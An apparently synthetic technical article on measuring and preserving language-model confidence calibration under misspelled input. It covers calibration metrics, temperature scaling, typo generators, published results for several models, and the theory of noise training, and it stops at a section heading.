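# Training language models on synthetic typos to keep their confidence calibrated on noisy text

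## What calibration means and how typos are simulated

When a language model answers a question or sorts a message, it also produces a probability for its answer. Much of the text these models process in use contains errors, because people mistype, autocorrect picks the wrong word and scanners misread letters. These errors lower the share of right answers. If the probabilities stay high, wrong answers can also go unchecked, because software often uses the probability to decide whether a person should check the result. One proposed defence is to corrupt text on purpose and fine-tune the model on it, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Another is to use a model that reads single bytes or characters instead of word pieces. Researchers have mostly tested whether these defences raise accuracy. Separate measurements are needed to show whether they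 also keep the probabilities in line with accuracy.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and picks the label with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence in its answer.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. The same match must hold at every other level of confidence. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Calibration describes groups of answers, so a user cannot be sure from it whether any one answer is right. A model can also be perfectly calibrated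 without being good, for example if it always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

Calibration matters in practice when a system acts alone above some confidence threshold and sends everything else to a person. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves that if a wrong action costs *C*ₑ and a human review costs *C*ᵣ, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ. If a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, the system should act alone only when its confidence is above 0.9. The proof assumes the system is calibrated. If answers with confidence 0.9 are right only 80% of the time on misspelled text, the system makes twice as many unreviewed mistakes at that level as its owner planned for.

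An accuracy score does not show whether a model is calibrated, and developers usually publish only accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public documentation of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none of them reported calibration figures.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

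$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.8, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. If 24 of the 40 are right, their accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

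The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and wide bins hide errors that cancel. Suppose 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right. With two bins, the first group would be overconfident by 0.1 and the second underconfident by 0.15, so ECE would be 0.12. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so ECE would be zero.

When data are scarce, narrow bins have the opposite problem and make ECE too high. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, chance moves the accuracy of a bin of 13 answers at confidence 0.8 by about 0.11 in either direction, and ECE counts every deviation as positive. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and scored it on samples of 200 answers with 15 bins of equal width. Across a million simulations, ECE was systematically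 large even though the true error was zero. Bins that each hold the same number of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The bias is worst for well-calibrated models, so a small test set can understate how well a method restored calibration. ECE on clean text and ECE on noisy text are comparable only if the bins and the number of answers match.

Another weakness of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, even though that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so it grows without limit as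 *p* approaches zero. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, only the true probabilities achieve the best score. Some papers, including Brom's, compute the Brier score over all the answer options instead of over right and wrong, which gives different numbers for the same model.

A fourth measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It measures ranking, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. The table applies all four measures to the 100 answers of the worked example, first with their original confidences, then with the first group corrected to 0.8, and then with every answer given the overall accuracy of 0.72 as its confidence.

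| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.596 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the calibration error without changing AUROC. The constant model also has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. It has the worst Brier score, but its log loss is slightly better than the original's because log loss heavily penalizes the original's twelve wrong answers at 0.9 confidence. A model could likewise keep its AUROC on misspelled text while its confidence rises far above its accuracy, and a study that reports only AUROC would not show this.

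### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated model leaves the model itself alone. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores *z* by a single number *T* before they become probabilities:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two labels whose scores are 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 at temperature *T* = 1 and 0.73 at *T* = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Whoever deploys the model picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on examples held out from training.

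Guo and colleagues found that this single number worked surprisingly well. It cut ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% on a two-way sentiment task with movie reviews, and from 8.0% to 4.1% on sorting news articles into 20 topics. It brought no improvement on a Reuters news dataset, where ECE was already below 1%. The method assumes that the held-out examples resemble the text the model will be used on later, so a temperature fitted on clean text may not suit text with typos. It also needs usable scores. Brom tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, which no temperature can change.

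### Three sources of confidence

A classifier produces one obvious number to use as its confidence. A generative model writes its answer one piece, or token, at a time, and there are at least three ways to measure its confidence.

The first method is to calculate confidence from the token probabilities. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but it makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.41 and a geometric mean of 0.74. *DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning on misspelled problems, takes the geometric mean over the tokens of the final answer only, excluding the reasoning before it.

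Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so confidence is 0.6. This method works even when a model's probabilities are unavailable, but it requires several runs per question and a way to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. As *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, agreement does not guarantee correctness; a model may repeat the same mistake in every sample.

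A user can also ask the model to state how sure it is, but the replies tend to be coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 as its confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When nearly all answers fall into two or three bins, ECE also becomes an unreliable estimate.

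The three numbers can differ for the same answer, and researchers have not settled which is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached conflicting conclusions, and shows that the measuring procedure can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical. A finding about token probabilities under typos is therefore weak evidence about the confidence the same model would express in words.

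### Programs that make typos

Researchers use both natural noise, which is misspelled text written by people, and synthetic noise, which a program adds to clean text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) used both in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, use the word "hybrid" for a program that inserts misspellings from lists of real ones. Synthetic noise is easy to produce, and researchers can control its amount and always have the clean original and its right answer, but it may not closely resemble real errors.

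Most generators combine a few operations on single characters. Here is one sentence under each.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The return form must arrive by 15 March. |
| Adjacent swap | The retrun form must arrive by 15 March. |
| Deletion | The retrn form must arrive by 15 March. |
| Insertion | The retuirn form must arrive by 15 March. |
| Random substitution | The retkrn form must arrive by 15 March. |
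| Keyboard neighbour | The retirn form must arrive by 15 March. |
| Scanning confusion | The retum form must arrive by 15 March. |

Typo generators differ in how they create errors. Belinkov and Bisk swap one pair of letters in every word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last letters in place. They also scramble whole words, turning "noise" into "iones". Shah and de Melo (2020), in *Correcting the Autocorrect*, counted which letters people confuse in 39,171 mistyped words from Twitter and reproduced those frequencies. They then ran a spelling corrector over the result and made it choose wrong suggestions, to produce errors that are valid words. The MulTypo generator of Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, follows the keyboard layout of each language, picks long words more often than short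 ones, and swaps two letters only when different hands type them.

Scanning errors depend on the shapes of letters rather than their positions on a keyboard. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) simulates them with pairs that scanners commonly confuse, such as "rn" and "m".

Many generators leave digits unchanged. A reader can recover "return" from "retrun" but not 15 from 16, and changing a number in a math problem changes the answer. The original label would then be wrong, and a test would count a correct reply as an error. Zhao and colleagues also exclude number words such as "three" and "million", and concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. The loss of realism is larger for scanned text, because confusions between numbers and letters account for 23.9% of the real scanning software errors that *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier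 Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) analyses. Even with digits protected, some labels can become wrong, since a random substitution can turn "now" into "not".

### Ten percent of what?

A noise rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to words or characters. In a text of 100 five-letter words, corrupting 10% of the words with one typo each produces 10 errors, while corrupting 10% of the characters produces about 50.

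Those errors also affect many words. When each character has an independent chance *ε* of corruption, a word of *k* letters stays intact with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. At *ε* = 0.1, 41% of five-letter words contain an error, and about 8% contain two or more. Shah and de Melo report similar rates for actual reviews. Corrupting 3.75% of characters damaged about 16% of words, 7.5% damaged 27% to 29%, and 15% damaged 42% to 48%. For four-letter words, the formula gives 14%, 27% and 48%.

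The relation fails when a generator concentrates its errors. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on English test pages by scrambling or replacing much of each chosen word, so only 4% to 8% of words changed. A character rate therefore does not fully describe the damage unless we also know how the program spreads the errors. Studies of typos use very different settings. Zhang and colleagues corrupt 30% of the words that are not numbers, Brom corrupts 5%, 10% or 20% of all words, and Zhao and colleagues corrupt up to 70%.

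Character noise is harsh partly because of how models read text. Before the model sees the text, a subword tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments. The tokenizer may keep "return" as one piece but has to build "retrun" from several unrelated ones, which is called re-segmentation. Tao and colleagues found that random character substitution altered the sequence of pieces 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words at the same nominal rate. They also tested nine models that judge how similar two sentences are. According to the decay rates they fitted, deleting 10% of words leaves about 86% of a model's score on clean text, while substituting 10% of characters leaves between 42% and 57%. These scores measure output quality, not calibration.

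### The defence and what to ask of it

In noise training, the developer fine-tunes the model on a mix of clean examples and copies corrupted by the generators. The corrupted copies keep their original labels, so that "retrun form" and "return form" both lead to the same answer. Brom, for instance, applies a randomly chosen operation to half of the training items and leaves the other half clean.

Whether training on synthetic typos is worthwhile depends on two things. The first is whether it brings the model's confidence back into line with its accuracy on noisy text, since the model could get more answers right and still be as overconfident as before. The second is how much accuracy or calibration the model loses on clean text, which may still be most of what it reads. Models that read bytes need to be checked for this loss too.

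## How typos pull confidence away from accuracy

A model with no defence could still be well calibrated on misspelled text, as long as its confidence fell as fast as its accuracy. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so typos change it by a simple difference:

$$\text{rise in ECE} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in average confidence}$$

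If typos lower accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70 and average confidence also drops by 0.20, ECE stays the same. If confidence doesn't change, ECE rises by 0.20. This assumes that ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which is true only when no bin is underconfident. But ECE is never smaller than that difference, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. This limit is useful when a study doesn't report confidence.

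### BERT on misspelled tweets

Zhang, Yao and colleagues published one of the first controlled tests in 2023, in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort Twitter messages into six emotions, and corrupted 4,000 test messages with a program that swaps, replaces, inserts and deletes letters. The noise rates appear to be percentages of words. In the paper's 16-word example sentence, the program damages one word at 10%, four at 20% and six at 30%. At 40% and 50%, it adds more errors to the same six words.

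| Noise rate | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature fitted on clean text | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.13% | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 83.53% | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 67.78% | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 51.60% | 0.291 | 0.284 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 37.25% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 31.15% | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.61 |

At 30% noise, BERT labelled about half the messages correctly, and its ECE was more than 14 times as high as on clean text. Its average confidence fell from at least 0.91 on clean text to at most 0.81 at 30% noise, but its accuracy fell by 42 points.

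ECE peaks at 40% noise and then dips, although accuracy is still falling. If BERT was overconfident in every bin, its confidence fell by 0.08 in that last step and its accuracy by 0.06. Anyone who looked only at ECE would think BERT did slightly better on the most damaged text than at 40% noise.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean text fails

Temperature scaling removed almost none of this error because the temperature was fitted on clean tweets, where BERT was already well calibrated. The best temperature for those tweets was about 1.03. In the earlier example of two labels with scores 2 and 0, dividing by 1.03 lowers confidence only from 0.881 to 0.875. Noisy text needed a much larger correction, which could not be estimated from clean examples.

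The same method did better on AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics, and on QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT was overconfident on both tasks even without noise, so the temperatures fitted on clean text were 1.71 for AG News and 1.52 for QNLI. They cut ECE on noisy text from 0.083 to 0.049 for AG News and from 0.133 to 0.079 for QNLI. These ECE figures are averages over typos and three kinds of word-level edits, such as swapping in synonyms.

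These higher temperatures were still only as high as the clean examples required, and about 60% of the error on noisy text remained on both tasks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose raising the temperature as the text gets noisier.

### Reasoning models that stay sure of their answers

Newer models that reason step by step show the same problem, in one case more sharply. In the DisCal study, Zhang and colleagues misspelled 30% of the non-number words in GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek-7B) fell 26.6 points, from 85.7% to 59.1%, and its ECE rose 26.1 points, from 0.097 to 0.358. If the model was overconfident in every bin, these figures mean its average confidence barely changed, going from 0.954 to 0.949.

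This probably has to do with the study measuring confidence at the tokens of the final answer. By then the model has already worked out a number and only has to copy it, which is easy even if a misspelled word caused an error in the calculation. Averaging uncertainty over every output token, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE of 0.249 for the same model on noisy GSM8K problems.

In one example, a real user made four typing errors in a question about rolling dice. The model correctly answered 25% with a confidence of 0.9995, but in five attempts it answered 25% three times and 100% twice. Another example in the paper, a problem about renovating a house, is weaker evidence. Five attempts produced four different answers, but the only typo was in the owner's name. The model took "increases by 150%" to refer to different things across attempts, and that phrase is just as unclear without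 the typo.

The study also compared ways of measuring confidence under noise. Besides token probabilities, it used agreement among five samples and "self-critique", in which the model re-examines its answer and states a confidence from 0 to 100. The results for DeepSeek-7B are below. SVAMP is an easier set of arithmetic problems, and AIME is a set of competition problems.

| Test set, 30% of non-number words misspelled | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples | Self-critique |
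|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, ECE | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K, ECE | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| AIME, ECE | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SVAMP, AUROC | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K, AUROC | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| AIME, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On GSM8K, agreement among samples had the lowest ECE of the three for all four models. On AIME, self-critique was best calibrated for three models, but its ECE for the fourth, DeepSeek-14B, was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over five trials.

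Sampling has an advantage because the answers vary more as noise increases. The average entropy of the five answers to a GSM8K problem, which is zero when they all agree, rose from 0.24 with 10% of words misspelled to 0.42 with 30%. The comparison somewhat favors sampling, though, because that method scores the most common of the five answers, which is usually right more often than the single answer the token method scores. The comparison also has no clean-text figures, so it ranks the measures on noisy text without showing how much the typos worsened each one.

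### Typed decision models: small changes, wide intervals

In other models, confidence drifts less from accuracy. Delaunay (2026) audited five open typed decision models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* These models take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing out an answer. Delaunay added typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words with at least three letters, leaving words such as "not" intact.

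The tests used three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In HANS, it does the same for sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. In the third, it sorts invented emergency patients by urgency.

Larger models changed fewer answers. With 20% of content words misspelled, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, changed 17% of its answers on e-SNLI. A 4-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter model each changed 8.3%, and a second 9-billion-parameter model changed 5.0%. These rates measure stability but not calibration, because they don't take confidence into account and they count a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

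The detailed calibration figures are for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B. When it chose among several options on e-SNLI, misspelling 20% of content words lowered its accuracy by 10 points and raised its ECE by 0.030 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.09). On HANS, its accuracy fell by 13 points and its ECE rose by 0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15). Accuracy and ECE barely changed on the emergency patients. Across three tasks, three noise rates and two question formats, only one interval for the change in ECE lay clearly above zero. With 10% of content words misspelled on HANS, ECE rose by 0.060 (0.01 to 0.10).

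These intervals are too wide to rule out real harm to calibration. Each test used about 150 texts, and with so few, chance can inflate ECE on both clean and noisy text. At 10% noise, BERT lost about as much accuracy as Tev1-0.8B lost on e-SNLI, and BERT's ECE rose by 0.079. The e-SNLI interval includes a rise that large.

Typos may reduce overconfidence in some cases. In the yes-or-no version of HANS, misspelling 20% of content words lowered accuracy by 14 points and ECE by 0.014, though the interval for the ECE change also includes zero. Delaunay suggests that the typos broke up the shared words that had made the model confidently wrong. HANS also hurt this model's calibration more than typos did. When the model had several options to choose from, its ECE on clean HANS text was 0.213, three times the increase that the heaviest typos caused.

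Modest average changes can still matter to a system that acts only when its confidence is above a threshold. Brom found that ordinary typing noise broke accuracy guarantees set on clean text, and that a single typo could overturn a decision made with a probability of 0.9999.

### When confidence stops ranking answers

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested whether typos disrupt the ranking that AUROC measures in diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in the positions where their probabilities are highest first, instead of writing from left to right.

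The researchers tested one such model, LLaDA-8B, on 400 GSM8K problems, both clean and with neighbouring characters swapped. The severity was 0.15, which they treat as comparable to changing about 16% of words. Accuracy fell from 56.0% on the clean problems to 37.3% on the noisy ones, but average confidence only fell from 0.988 to 0.982. The model was already badly overconfident on the clean problems, with an ECE of 0.428, and the typos raised this to 0.610. On the noisy problems, average confidence was just 0.002 higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

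The researchers ran the same test on a second diffusion model and on two ordinary models that write from left to right.

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| DREAM-7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Left to right | 0.624 | 0.612 |

On noisy text, both diffusion models' rankings end up close to chance, but LLaMA-3-8B's ranking worsened the most. On average, the diffusion models trailed the others by 0.068 on clean text and 0.063 on noisy text, so the typos did not widen the difference. The table therefore does not support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that noise harms the ranking more in diffusion models. A better ranking also did not ensure good calibration. On the noisy problems, LLaMA-3-8B had an ECE of 0.576, almost as high as LLaDA's.

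The program did not protect digits, but faulty labels do not seem to explain the loss of ranking. In the 46% of problems where every number was left intact, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.550, slightly lower than in the full set. On the problems that another model judged to be unchanged in meaning, LLaDA's accuracy was 33%, again no better than overall.

LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as noise severity rose from 0.05 to 0.30, but its ranking did not always get worse. Its AUROC was 0.627 at a severity of 0.05, 0.614 at 0.10 and 0.575 at 0.15, but 0.671 at 0.30, about the same as on clean text. Some of this variation is chance, since the 95% interval around 0.575 runs from 0.517 to 0.633.

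Real misspellings did less damage than swapped characters. When the researchers replaced words with entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, AUROC fell only from 0.666 to 0.633. The replacements changed 15.9% of words and no numbers. This comparison is rough because LLaDA's accuracy in this test was 76.5%, well above its 56.0% on clean text in the main experiment, so the two tests probably differed in more than the typos.

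LLaDA's internal activations contain enough information for a simple classifier to tell clean prompts from corrupted ones almost perfectly. Yadav and colleagues propose that the model turns the garbled text into some coherent problem and solves that one. Its confidence would then reflect how consistent the solution is, not whether the problem is the one the user meant.

In a test of this explanation, LLaDA rewrote the garbled problems it had got wrong and then solved its own versions. It repeated its earlier wrong answer 27% of the time and reached the right one 23% of the time. LLaMA-3-8B did almost the same on its own confident errors, which suggests that both models repair text about equally well. But LLaDA was more confident in its wrong answers, averaging 0.983 compared with 0.887 for LLaMA. These results fit the explanation but do not settle it, because about half of the second attempts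 gave an answer that was neither the earlier one nor the correct one.

### Why the gap varies

The studies differ too much to compare exactly, but the formula at the start helps separate how much accuracy a model loses from how much of that loss is matched by a drop in its confidence.

| Model and task | Noise | Fall in accuracy | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | 30% of non-number words | 0.266 | 0.261 |
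| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | Swapped characters, severity 0.15 | 0.187 | 0.182 |
| BERT, emotions | 10%, apparently of words | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| BERT, emotions | 30%, apparently of words | 0.415 | 0.271 |
| Tev1-0.8B, HANS | 20% of content words | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Tev1-0.8B, e-SNLI | 20% of content words | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| Tev1-0.8B, emergency patients | 20% of content words | 0.013 | −0.011 |

In the two models that generate a worked solution, calibration error rose by nearly as much as accuracy fell. In BERT and in Tev1-0.8B on the two sentence tasks, the rise was between 30% and 82% of the drop in accuracy. The share is likely smaller because these models compute their probabilities directly from the damaged text, so a garbled word can make the label less certain. When a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning commits it to one reading of the text before it answers.

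How much accuracy typos remove also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues found that typos do the most harm when a model has to generate text or reason. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few typos substantially reduced reasoning performance. Losses on simpler language tasks can be small. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) measured average losses of 2.3 to 4.3 points from real misspellings. One misread word can make a whole calculation wrong, but a description of a patient may contain several clues to the same answer.

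The kind of typo can matter as much as the number. The DisCal study fixed the noise rate at 30% of words and measured an ECE on GSM8K of 0.149 for swaps, 0.181 for deletions, 0.490 for insertions and 0.557 for substitutions. The order was the same on SVAMP and AIME. The inserted and substituted characters include digits and symbols, so "sprint" can become "s9rint", which may be especially confusing in a maths problem. The study does not give accuracy by type of typo, so it is unclear whether insertions and substitutions led to fewer right answers or higher confidence than the others.

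Larger models are often better calibrated on noisy text, but not always. On noisy GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-14B had an ECE of 0.275, against 0.358 for the 7B version. On AIME the difference was smaller, with 0.472 for the 7B version, 0.456 for the 14B and 0.423 for the 32B, but Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.771. Zhao and colleagues found clear accuracy losses in both small and large models. They add that training a model to follow instructions raises its accuracy on clean text but may make it more vulnerable to typos.

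### A coding score that rose with typos

In one experiment, typos seemed to make a model more accurate. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, apparently of characters, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9% while the smaller Claude Haiku's rose by 22%. An early explanation was that harder text made Haiku put in more effort, but its outputs got shorter. Small models from other developers showed no such gain, and Haiku did worse with typos on two other benchmarks.

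Haiku scored higher with more typos because of how the grading program worked. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the program checked only the last. With more typos, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program found the right code more often. Counting all the blocks removed the improvement.

The post measures only accuracy, but the same mistake would distort a calibration test. If confidence had stayed the same, the false rise in accuracy would have made an overconfident model look better calibrated. A format change that lowered accuracy would have made typos look more harmful than they were.

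The writers put the human typo rate at about 3% and found that the models' accuracy mostly held up at that level. That finding doesn't show whether the models' confidence still matches their accuracy. A search found no late-2026 tests of the leading general-purpose models that measured calibration on misspelled text. The largest models for which the DisCal study reports an ECE on such text have 32 billion parameters.

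## What training on corrupted text should do to confidence in theory

Temperature scaling failed on misspelled tweets because the temperature was fitted on clean ones. Noise training pairs corrupted text with the right answers, so the model could in principle learn how often it is wrong on such text. The training loss determines what it should learn.

### The ideal minimiser

Developers usually train a classifier by lowering its log loss. Let *λ* be the share of corrupted examples in the training data, and *f*(*y* | *x*) the probability the model gives to label *y* after reading text *x*. The loss is a mixture of two averages:

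$$L(f) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[-\log f(y \mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy}}[-\log f(y \mid x)]$$

The model gets no flag that tells it which average an example belongs to. It has only the text as it stands, so the two averages amount to one average over a single pool of texts. Suppose that among all examples in the pool that read exactly *x*, 75% carry label A and 25% carry label B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.95, its average loss on that text is 0.79. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.75 it reaches its minimum of 0.56. The same holds for every text and any number of labels, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. The ideal model therefore reports the true probability of each label given the text as seen:

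$$f^*(y \mid x) = (1-w(x))\,P_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x) + w(x)\,P_{\text{noisy}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight *w*(*x*) is the probability that a text reading *x* came from the corrupted part of the pool.

This model is calibrated on the training mixture, because on every text its confidence equals the probability that its answer is right.

A real model can only approximate this ideal, and a low loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, which can only fit one smooth curve from low to high probability. When the true probabilities rise in steps, the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated, although logistic regression could also have predicted 0.5 for every input, which is perfectly calibrated in this example.

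They also prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its final probabilities would lower its loss. Large networks plausibly come close to meeting this condition, since a few extra layers could make any simple adjustment and training would already have found one that helped. Developers can check part of this condition after noise training by fitting a temperature on held-out examples from the same mixture. If the temperature clearly lowers the loss, some calibration error remains.

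### Calibration at each noise rate

A user needs more than calibration on the mixture. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) describes a classifier that gives patients in two hospitals a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of those patients are ill, and in the other 95% are. If both hospitals have the same number of these patients, 0.9 is correct for the pooled group but too high for the first hospital and too low for the second.

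Noise rates can take the place of the hospitals. The ideal model is calibrated on clean and on noisy text separately if *w*(*x*) is always close to 0 or 1, which means that the text alone is enough to determine whether a program has damaged it. The formula then reduces to the clean probability for clean text and the noisy probability for noisy text. With several noise rates, the condition is that the noise rate adds no information about the label beyond what the text provides.

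Many typos meet this condition. "Retrun" is not a word, and few clean texts contain it. Yadav and colleagues found that the activations of the diffusion model LLaDA separate clean from corrupted prompts almost perfectly. Errors that form valid words are harder to detect. Suppose a company sorts messages into open and closed cases, and one reads "The refund has not arrived." In the clean data, every message with this wording is an open case. In the corrupted data, 4% of them originally read "The refund has now arrived" and are closed. If the wording is equally common in both parts, the ideal confidence that the case is open is 0.98, which is 0.02 too low for the messages in the clean data and 0.02 too high for those in the corrupted data.

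*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a formal version of the idea that visible damage is enough. For all but a few network sizes, a larger network with nearly the lowest possible loss is close to calibrated on every large enough group of inputs that a small network could pick out. If the larger network were overconfident on misspelled texts, for example, adding a small typo detector that lowers its confidence there would reduce the loss, so the original could not have been near the minimum.

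The guarantee is weaker for rare groups, because it limits the gap multiplied by the group's share of the data. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up half the data can have a gap of up to 0.02, but one that makes up 5% can have a gap of up to 0.20. A developer who adds only a few corrupted examples therefore gets little assurance about them. The theorem covers tasks with two labels and assumes that training reaches a near-minimal loss. The researchers stress that it does not apply to any particular training algorithm.

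### When the model cannot tell clean from noisy

Suppose a model gets 95% of clean texts and 75% of noisy texts right, can't tell them apart, and is trained on an equal mix of the two. The best confidence for it to report is then 0.85 on every text. How well that matches its accuracy in use depends on how much of the traffic is noisy.

| Share of noisy text in use | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
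|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.85 | Underconfident by 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.85 | Underconfident by 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | None |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.85 | Overconfident by 0.10 |

A researcher who tests this model on an equal mix of clean and noisy text would measure an ECE of zero, but both errors still cost money under Brom's threshold rule. If a mistake costs as much as five reviews, the threshold is 0.8 and the system acts on every text. Its mistakes on noisy text then cost an average of 1.25 reviews per text, when reviewing each text would cost only one. If a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.9 and people review everything, including clean texts, where mistakes would have cost an average of only half a review per text.

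Matching the training mixture to the traffic closes the overall gap between confidence and accuracy but makes the model worse calibrated on noisy text. With a tenth of the training examples corrupted and the same accuracies, the model's confidence would be 0.93, which is 0.02 too low on clean text and 0.18 too high on noisy text. A model calibrated at each noise rate avoids this trade-off because it stays calibrated under any mixture of those rates, as Wald and colleagues note.

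Training favours distinguishing clean text from noisy text. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model that reports 0.85 confidence on all text in the equal mix has a log loss of 0.423, while one that reports 0.95 on clean text and 0.75 on noisy text has a log loss of 0.380.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

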